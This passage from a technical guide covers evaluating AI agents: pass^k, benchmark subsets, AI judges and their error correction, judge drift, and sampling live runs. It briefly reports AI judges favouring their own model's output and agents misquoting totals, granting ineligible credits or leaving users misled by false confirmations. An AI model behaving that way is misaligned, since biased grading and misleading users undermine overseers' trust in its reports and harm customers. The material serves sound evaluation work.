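Real agents fall in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%, so the tasks clearly differed a lot in difficulty for this agent.

To estimate pass^k, a team should run more than k trials per task. If a task passes c of m trials, the estimate is the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. For a task that passes 8 of 10 trials, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. Every group of five contains at least one success, so pass@5 is 100%. The team averages these values over all tasks. Raising the overall pass rate to the fifth power gives the wrong answer unless all tasks are equally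 hard.

### Running fewer tasks

Comparing two versions on 300 tasks with five trials each takes 3,000 runs. When a change affects only the harness, replay can avoid some of the live model and tool calls. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record an agent's model responses and tool results, then feed chosen parts of the record back while the new code runs live. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, the resulting tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time. However, the model was simulated, and replaying old responses can't show how a new model or prompt would behave.

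Teams can also run only part of the set and estimate the full score. There are four main methods:

- **Random subset.** The team picks tasks at random and reports their pass rate.
- **Reuse of stable verdicts.** If a task has passed (or failed) nearly every recent run, the team assumes the same result again and runs only the others.
- **Fixed subset.** The team uses past results to choose tasks spread over the whole range of difficulty, then runs the same ones each time.
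- **Adaptive testing.** A program picks each task according to the results so far, much as some school examinations adjust to the student.

The last two usually rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

pass probability = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

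Each version of the agent has one number for ability, and each task has one number for difficulty. A program fits both to past results on the same scale. The probability that a version succeeds at a task is given by the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is ability minus difficulty. A version with ability 2 has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 2, an 88% chance at difficulty 0, and a 27% chance at difficulty 3.

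An adaptive test based on this model picks the task whose result is hardest to predict, the one with a pass probability closest to 50%. It then updates its estimate of the agent's ability and repeats. Afterwards, it fills in predicted pass probabilities for the tasks it skipped.

The Rasch model assumes that a better version is more likely to pass every task. But a new prompt might improve an agent's answers to policy questions and make its calculations worse. More complex models estimate several abilities for each version and how much each task depends on each ability. All these models need reliable data, and Wang cautions that a small number of tasks can't provide it when an agent's results vary a lot between trials. Wang also cites earlier studies in which item response theory worked poorly on language models.

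### The Meta study

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, compared all four methods on an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its evaluation set has 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours. The researchers had 574 runs from 52 days, recorded as developers changed the agent. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to fit the methods and the 287 later ones to test them, as a team would have to do in practice. (The method that reuses verdicts kept updating from the previous seven days.)

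For each later run, the estimated score was compared with the score on the full set. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions | About 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Reuse of stable verdicts | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Fixed subset spread over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability (Rasch) | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
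| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

The fixed-subset figures combine the results on the chosen questions with Rasch predictions for the others. Without the predictions, the errors were only slightly larger, at 2.71, 1.43 and 1.06. To choose the subset, the researchers sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal groups and took the middle question of each. With 200 or more questions, more elaborate selection by clustering did worse than random choice.

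Reusing verdicts gave the least accurate scores, probably because it treats a question that passes 85% of the time as one that always passes. It still ranked the runs from best to worst nearly as well as the other methods. Its more basic flaw is that it can't catch a regression on a question the team has stopped running and assumes will pass. This method would stop running regression tasks in particular, because a working agent passes them almost every time.

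Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate method at every size, but Meta deployed the fixed subset. Developers can choose 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions and know in advance what will run. The questions can run in parallel, while an adaptive test must wait for results before picking the next question. Every version also answers the same questions, so developers can see which results changed. For a team that wants paired comparisons, this may matter more than the lost accuracy, because adaptive tests can give two versions largely different questions.

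The fixed subset also worked on other agents. She and Lin applied it, without refitting, to 299 runs of five other agent families with different tools, harnesses and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for a random subset. Across all the runs, the fixed subset had a lower error than a random one at 11 of the 12 sizes tested, but the gain varied by family. For one family, 100 fixed questions gave an error of 3.55 points, against 3.32 for 100 random ones. The other agents answered the same 519 questions, so a team with a different set would need to fit its own subset. A day of runs may be enough for this, since a subset of 200 questions fitted to a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one fitted to four weeks of runs. The agent in those runs was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, which may explain why one day was enough.

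The study measured how closely a subset reproduces the full score and the ranking of runs, but not whether it catches regressions at a release threshold. She and Lin leave the rates of missed regressions and false alarms to future work. A subset can have a small average error and still miss a serious fault. Suppose a change to the refund agent breaks five of the shop's 300 tasks, all involving gift cards. A random subset of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of the five, and on average it contains fewer than two. A subset spread over difficulty isn't especially likely to include them, because gift-card tasks may be easy, hard or anything in between. Rasch predictions could even hide the fault by filling in likely passes for the broken tasks.

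She and Lin recommend refitting the subset after major changes and running the full set periodically to check the estimates. The shop could use 100 tasks for quick feedback while an engineer edits a prompt. It should always add the tasks where a failure would cost the most, such as refunds above the permitted limit. Before deciding on a release, it should run all 300 tasks on both versions and compare the results task by task.

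## Task-specific checks, AI judges and correcting for their errors

Every pass or fail in such a comparison comes from a grader, and graders make mistakes. A program is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may reject a good answer in a form its author didn't foresee. An AI judge can handle free text and tasks with many good answers, but it costs more and can give different verdicts on the same run. Human experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using programs where possible, AI judges where programs won't work, and people mainly to check the AI judges.

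### Matching the grader to the work

For code, the usual grader is a program that runs tests. SWE-bench Verified accepts a fix only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

To check a transaction, a program compares the final database with the required one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of returns, bookings and insurance requests, reports the differences field by field, which exposes side effects such as a duplicate ticket. Thirty of its cases also include a yes-or-no question about the final message, to check requirements that the database can't show.

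Research tasks have no single right answer, and experts may disagree about what counts as thorough. Anthropic suggests checking whether the retrieved sources support each claim, whether the answer covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. An AI judge can do much of this checking, but the team should often compare its verdicts with those of experts.

An AI judge grades conversations against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Without that option, the judge may invent a reason for a verdict.

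A refund involves both a transaction and a conversation, so it needs several graders. These are possible checks for the customer who bought two lamps with card 4417 and received one broken:

| Check | Grader | Works on live runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one new refund, of $60, to card 4417; second lamp unchanged | Program | No |
| Total refunds don't exceed what the customer paid | Program | Yes |
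| The refund went to the card that paid for the order | Program | Yes |
| The identity check succeeded before the payment request | Program | Yes |
| The closing message matches the payment record | Program or AI judge | Yes |
| The complaint qualifies under the damaged-goods rule | AI judge; a person for doubtful cases | Yes, with errors |
| The explanation was clear and polite | AI judge | Yes, with errors |

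The first check needs an answer that the team worked out in advance, which live requests don't have. The other program checks compare records with each other or with a rule that holds for every refund. Network engineers have long used similar checks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes existing tools that can test whether a proposed change would make part of a network unreachable or violate a policy, without being given the one correct configuration.

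A run that breaks one of these rules almost certainly contains an error, but it may still be wrong even if it passes them all. For example, an agent that refunds $60 for a lamp that arrived intact will pass every program check that works on live runs.

### When the steps matter

As with the lamp task, grading the result is safer than grading a fixed sequence of steps. It is also safer to add only the restrictions the shop actually has, such as an identity check before payment and a ban on opening another customer's record.

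Grading only the result can miss procedural violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 63 airline runs by one model that received full marks for the result but that an AI judge flagged for breaking procedure. A manual review confirmed violations in 60 of the runs. In one, the agent quoted a total of $282 when its tools implied $542. In another, it offered a $100 certificate to a customer who wasn't eligible. The review covered only flagged runs, so it shows that the judge's flags were reliable but not how many violations the judge missed.

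Step checks can also penalise an agent for skipping a step it was never told to take. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks runs against them. In one airline run, the final state was perfect, but AgentPex marked the agent down for not looking up the booking again after cancelling it. The extra lookup is useful, since a cancellation can fail silently, but the requirement came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted rather than from the agent's instructions. A team that wants this step should add it to the instructions before penalising the agent for skipping it.

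### What the judge needs to see

An AI judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input, but a careless test can make it seem to. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), Mohammadi built a simulated support desk, inserted faults into correct runs and labelled all 400 resulting runs exactly. Four types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply still flagged 34–76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It would have flagged the original, correct runs just as often, because its input for them was the same.

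Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. For this judge, the difference was zero. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, the difference rose to 0.69. When the judge was told to check each step, the difference reached 1.00, meaning it flagged every faulty run and none of the originals. Real faults are less clear-cut than these, but the experiment strongly supports giving the refund judge the tool calls and payment record and telling it to check them.

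### Validating a judge against people

Before a team relies on a judge, it should have people label some of the same runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is a good model. Three experts each labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the judge. If the experts had seen more than the judge, some disagreements could have been due to the judge's missing information rather than its bad judgement.

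Suppose the refund agent fails in 4% of its 10,000 weekly runs, and an AI judge reads all of them:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Good runs | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the judge flags, here 320 of 400, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good runs that it passes, here 9,120 of 9,600, or 95%. Even at these rates, the judge's flags give a failure rate of 8%, twice the true figure, and only 40% of them are correct. This is because good runs are so much more common than failures that the 480 it wrongly flags outnumber the 320 failures it catches.

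Raw agreement hides this problem. The judge gives the right verdict on 94.4% of runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If people flagged 4% of runs at random and the judge independently flagged 8% at random, they would agree on 88.6% of runs. The observed agreement is 94.4%, so kappa is (0.944 − 0.886)/(1 − 0.886), or 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge that never flags anything scores 0.

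Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the runs were failures, the same judge would agree with people less often, on 87.5% of runs, but its kappa would rise to 0.75. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, would be 0.75 in both cases. It equals the flag rate on failed runs minus the flag rate on good ones, the difference Mohammadi calculates for matched pairs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J. A team should report sensitivity and specificity as well, because a judge that misses failures can have the same J as one that raises false alarms.

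Published results for agent judges are often good. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone-operating agents, reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on individual criteria across 100 runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, though from only ten samples in each of two benchmarks. Both judges checked explicit criteria. On looser questions, even people disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, two trained annotators choosing the better of two chatbot answers had a kappa of 0.48. If two people agree this poorly, the team should clarify the criteria before attributing disagreement to the judge.

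Rule-based graders need validation too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier study, AgentRewardBench, which compared expert labels on 1,302 web runs with the verdicts of 12 AI judges and of several benchmarks' own rule-based graders. The rule-based graders reported too few successes.

### Correcting the reported failure rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a correct average. The reported rate is a mixture of caught failures and false alarms:

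reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund judge, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75, or 4%. The correction applies only to the average, so 60% of the individual flags are still wrong.

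*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval must account for error from both the limited number of runs judged and the limited number of human labels used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Judging more runs reduces only the first source of error.

When failures are rare, errors in specificity affect the corrected failure rate more than errors in sensitivity. If the team estimates specificity at 93% instead of the true 95%, the corrected rate falls from 4% to 1.4%. At 97%, it rises to 6.5%, and at 91% it is negative, which is impossible. Estimating sensitivity at 70% instead of the true 80% only raises the corrected rate to 4.6%. Most of the labels should therefore go to good runs, which are also the easiest to find.

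The denominator is Youden's J, so a weak judge magnifies every error in the estimates. A J of 0.1 multiplies them by ten. When J is zero, the judge flags good and failed runs equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

Lee and colleagues also examine when a corrected judge estimates the failure rate better than the same human labels would alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and failed runs must be about 85% accurate when half the runs fail, and about 97% accurate when 4% fail. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, whatever the true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The refund judge is not accurate enough, so if the shop already has human labels for a random sample of runs from the same week, it should not rely on the correction formula.

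### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unusual sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a refined version, PPI++:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 250 runs chosen at random from 10,000 and find 12 failures, or 4.8%. An AI judge flags 9.2% of those 250 runs but only 8% of all 10,000. The sample probably has a higher failure rate than the full set, so the estimate for the full set should be lower than 4.8%.

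The weight λ determines how far to adjust the human failure rate. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives an estimate of 3.6%. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, and that value depends on how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. For this judge, λ is about 0.39 and the estimate is 4.3%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the human failure rate would be almost unchanged.

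With 250 random labels, 10,000 judged runs and a true failure rate of 4%, the typical 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.39 | ±2.1 points |

The table omits the judge's raw rate because it is off by 4 points no matter how many runs are judged. PPI++ with about 250 human labels is as precise as about 350 human labels without a judge. Saving about 100 labels is useful, but people still have to supply most of them.

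PPI++ needs human labels from the runs it is measuring. Suppose the shop reuses last month's labels after the true failure rate has risen to 10%. The judge now marks 12.5% of runs as failures. PPI++ adds 0.39 × (12.5 − 8) to the old 4% and gets 5.8%, which misses most of the increase. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75, which equals the true rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true rate differed between the labelled runs and the new ones.

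The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If the new failures are refunds to the wrong card, and the judge is bad at spotting those, its sensitivity has fallen and the corrected rate will be too low. A team should use PPI++ if it has fresh random labels. If it has only older labels, it can use the Rogan–Gladen formula, provided that the judge is strong and the failures are similar to those in the labels.

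### Comparing two versions of an agent

A judge's error rates can change from one version of an agent to the next, so a correction based on the old version's rates can be wrong for the new one. Suppose the shop's old and new prompts both fail in 4% of runs, but the new one produces a style that the judge rates more favorably, so the judge wrongly flags only 3% of its good runs instead of 5%. Correcting with the old error rates would make the new version appear to fail in 1.4% of runs.

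Fiedler found a more extreme case using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

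A judge may also favour answers from its own model or model family, which matters when a shop compares agents built on different companies' models. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with trusted reference judgements. Awuni and colleagues hold the answers fixed and compare judges. In their panel of four older model families, each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The cruder method of comparing one judge's support for different families made the strongest family look very biased and the weakest almost neutral.

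Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and ranked all the answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it, and all eight favoured their own. The answers carried no model names, so hiding names does not prevent this bias, and adding them reduced it slightly.

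AI judges can favor their own output even when they grade against yes-or-no criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a given test. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the coding criteria, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failure as a pass in its own code as in code by unrelated models. On simple writing instructions, most of the twelve judges also favored their own output, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

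*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no visible self-preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers with a detailed rubric. It tested only one model from each family, so it can't rule out the bias in general. The size of the bias clearly varies with the judge and the task, so a shop choosing between two models can't assume it is small. A judge from a third family is a sensible start, but the shop still needs human labels for both agents.

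Judges that compare two answers side by side are also sensitive to the order of the answers. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, swapping the order changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. A team that uses this method should run every comparison in both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes.

### When the judge changes

A judge is a model too, and its provider can update it. If an update makes the refund judge wrongly flag 10% of good runs instead of 5%, the reported failure rate rises from 8% to 12.8% even though the agent has not changed.

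A newer version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one, and it isn't reliably better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on a small test set, but the difference was unclear on a larger one. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific critique of each. Among the proposals ranked in the top 30%, 59% changed. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

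Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 judge calls before switching judges. If the new judge gives more than half the items the same score, or barely separates good items from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it. If the ranking changes by more than it usually does between two runs of the same version, the team should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the general level of the scores has moved, adjusting them is enough. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data. The test for identical scores also doesn't suit a pass/fail judge. The refund judge, for example, rightly passes more than 90% of runs, so the shop should compare sensitivity and specificity instead.

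An unannounced update to the judge is harder to catch because a falling score could mean a worse agent or a harsher judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, alongside new work. Because the anchors and their labels never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

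Li tested this on chatbot answers by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through a stream of 1,200 items. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. Using too few anchors can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, this error occurred in 48 of 60 runs with the smaller set, because the alarm for falling quality went off first.

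Teams often compare recent scores with a baseline at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. On streams where nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time, because each comparison was another chance of a false alarm. Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

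For the refund agent, the shop can request a dated version of the judge and keep a few hundred labelled runs as anchors. When the judge changes, the team has the new judge score those runs and recalculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the existing labels. If the shop changes its own rules, the runs need new labels. For example, if refunds for damaged goods start to require a photo, some runs that people marked as correct become failures, and a judge that follows the new rule will seem to have drifted when compared with the old labels.

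## Choosing which live runs to review and estimating the failure rate

The team needs human labels to estimate the failure rate, whether or not it uses an AI judge. But people can read only a small share of the refund agent's 10,000 weekly runs. Picking runs at random gives a fair estimate of how often the agent fails, while picking the most suspicious runs turns up more failures to learn from. One set of reviews can serve both purposes, as long as the team records how likely it was to pick each run.

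### A random sample of 200

The team starts with a list of every run that ended during the week, including runs that crashed, runs the customer abandoned and runs the agent passed to staff. A program gives each run a random number, and reviewers take the 200 runs with the lowest numbers. They shouldn't swap a long, confusing transcript for an easier one, because long runs may fail more often.

Suppose they find 8 failures, or 4%. The standard error formula used for test scores gives 1.4 percentage points here, and a 95% range from 1.3% to 6.7%. That symmetrical range works badly when failures are few. If reviewers found none, it would run from 0% to 0%, as if 200 good runs proved the agent perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

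(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of reviewed runs that failed, n is the number of reviews, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 failures in 200 reviews, the interval is 2.0% to 7.7%, so the week's 10,000 runs could include 200 to 770 failures. Pooling four such weeks, with 32 failures in 800 reviews, would narrow the interval to 2.8% to 5.6%, but it can hide a change in the failure rate partway through.

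When reviewers find no failures in n randomly chosen runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the rule of three. For 200 reviews, that is 1.5%, or 150 failures in a week of 10,000 runs. At that rate, 200 randomly chosen runs would all be good about 5% of the time.

Comparing each week's interval with a fixed limit leads to false alarms, as repeated checks on a judge do. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library with a test that avoids this. The test needs about 50 human labels a week. It averages all the weeks so far, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm when the agent gets worse. Averaging only recent weeks makes the test more sensitive.

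### Rare faults

A random sample of 200 runs will probably miss a fault that affects one run in a thousand. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it, which would take 15 weeks at 200 a week. By then, the fault would have affected about 150 runs.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) does the same calculation for audits of research done by AI. If 25% of the audited work is faulty, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in a thousand pieces of work is faulty, the same chance requires about 4,600 audits. The paper therefore recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit when failures are rare, while choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling to track trends.

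As an agent's failure rate falls, estimating it with the same relative precision takes more reviews. Estimating a 4% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 random reviews, while estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of a point takes about 6,100. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a related result for calibration, which is harder to check in better models.

A program can check all 10,000 runs for some rare faults, so the shop doesn't need a sample to find those. For faults that only a reader would notice, it helps to review a larger share of the runs most likely to have them. Suppose 8 of the week's 10 faulty runs are among the 1,000 that look riskiest. Reviewing 100 of those 1,000 and 100 of the other 9,000 gives a 58% chance of finding at least one faulty run.

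### Reviewing risky runs more heavily

Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The shop could score each run's risk from the refund amount, the number of cards on file and any failed tool calls. The 1,000 highest-scoring runs form one stratum and the other 9,000 form the second. Suppose reviewers read 100 runs from each stratum and find 22 failures in the first and 2 in the second.

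The raw failure rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%, but half of the reviewed runs came from the risky tenth of all runs. To correct for this, the team weights each reviewed run by the inverse of its chance of selection. A risky run had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts as 10 runs, and each of the others counts as 90. With 22 failures among the risky runs and 2 among the others, the estimated total is 22 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 400 failures, or 4.0% of the week's runs.

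Reviewers have found 24 failures to study, three times the 8 expected from a simple random sample. But the 95% margin of error narrows only from ±2.7 points to ±2.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 9,000 ordinary runs, which got only 100 reviews. One more failure among those 100 would have raised the estimated failure rate to 4.9%.

Neyman allocation is the division of reviews that gives the most precise estimate. It gives each stratum a share of the reviews proportional to

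number of runs × √(p(1 − p))

where p is now the failure rate in that stratum. This comes to about 414 for the risky runs and 1,260 for the others, so the risky runs should get about 50 of the 200 reviews. The table compares several divisions. The last column shows the margin if the risk score is useless and both strata fail at 4%.

| Reviews (risky / other) | Failures found, on average | Margin of error | Margin if the score is useless |
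|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 200 | 8 | ±2.7 points | ±2.7 points |
| 20 / 180 (proportional) | 8 | ±2.6 points | ±2.7 points |
| 50 / 150 (Neyman) | 14 | ±2.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| 100 / 100 | 24 | ±2.6 points | ±3.5 points |
| 150 / 50 | 34 | ±3.6 points | ±4.9 points |

In practice, the team has to guess the failure rates from earlier reviews or automatic scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested guesses from an automatic scorer on datasets that people had already labelled in full, so each estimate could be compared with the true value. For 13 of 19 question-answering systems, uneven allocation reduced the squared error compared with proportional allocation. The change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scorer rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly right, so the method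 cut that group's reviews from 25 to 5, even though people had rejected 23% of those answers.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting by grouping items into strata by automatic score and sampling from each stratum in proportion to its size. On their three datasets of human preferences, this reduced the squared error by 7–38% compared with sampling that ignored the score. Adding the best PPI++-style linear correction removed only another 1–5%, because stratifying had already captured most of the information in the scores.

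Pinterest has sampled posts by risk every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

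In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts that were unlikely to be selected then carried very large weights. Making the score less accurate widened the intervals by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average.

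In active testing, a related method, a program chooses which test cases people label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a plain average over the chosen cases is biased and uses a weighted estimate instead. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies Neyman's rule to the same problem.

These methods require a record of how the team chose the runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which samples agent runs for error analysis, stores each run's stratum and selection probability with the run's record. *PinSieve* (2026), an account of a production system that sorts content by quality, warns that evaluation can become biased if selection probabilities aren't recorded.

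Commercial tools can change these probabilities in easily missed ways. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a service that scores live runs about every ten minutes. Developers set the percentage of runs to sample, a maximum per round and optional filters. Suppose the shop samples 10% of runs, with a maximum of 20 per round. The service would score 5 runs in a quiet round of 50. In a busy round of 400, it would stop at 20, or 5%, so each run scored in that round should count twice as much as one from the quiet round.

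### Why complaints, ratings and flags can't give the rate

Many users never report a failure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that failed, the user gave no sign of a problem, and only 12% were clearly visible failures. Most conversations had one user message, which left little chance to object, but even in longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. When newer models answered 2,000 of the single-message requests, they failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. People probably complain more readily about missing money than about a poor chatbot answer, but not while they still believe an agent's false confirmation.

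The customers who leave ratings are also not typical. Suppose 400 of the week's 10,000 runs fail, and customers click thumbs-down on 20% of those and thumbs-up on 2% of the other 9,600. The shop receives 80 negative and 192 positive ratings, so 29% are negative, although only 4% of runs failed. If a larger button then doubles the response from satisfied customers, the negative share falls to 17% with no change in the agent. The original counts would also fit 800 failures with a 10% response rate, so the shop can't work out how many runs failed from ratings alone.

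*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated this kind of bias on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The average rating was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction left an error of 4 to 13 points when it used outside knowledge about how often people respond, and 22 to 33 points when it didn't. Even a 4-point error would equal the refund agent's entire failure rate.

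Users can also approve of harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. A refund agent could likewise get high ratings by approving claims that the shop's policy forbids.

The wording of users' messages helps only a little in detecting dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for detecting dissatisfaction that users had reported separately. In English conversations, the best method's average precision was up to 15 points above the 17.8% expected from random guessing.

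Reviewing automatically flagged runs finds more failures than reviewing the same number at random, but it still misses many. *EviSearch* (2026) uses several AI agents to extract data from clinical trials and flags doubtful entries for people to check. The flagged entries made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors, so most errors weren't flagged. Checking the flagged entries raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while checking the same number at random raised it to 93.0%.

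Some of the runs a team reviews must always be drawn at random from all runs. The risk score is based on past failures, so it may miss a new fault that affects runs that look routine. For example, if the payment service starts treating dollars as cents, a simple $60 refund will still get a low risk score. A team that reviews only high-scoring runs will have no evidence that the others are going wrong.

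The US Internal Revenue Service keeps the two kinds of review separate. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people underreport, and it chooses other returns by risk to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to combine the two, using data from past audits. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment led to badly biased estimates. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it. The paper also tested a method that favours risky returns but gives every return a known chance of selection, which guarantees an unbiased estimate.

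### Several runs from one customer

A random sample of individual runs represents the week fairly even if some customers account for many of the runs. But reviewers may prefer to pick customers and read all their runs, which makes each case easier to follow. Runs from the same customer, like variants of one test task, aren't independent, because an agent that mishandles a customer's unusual order is likely to do so again.

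The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

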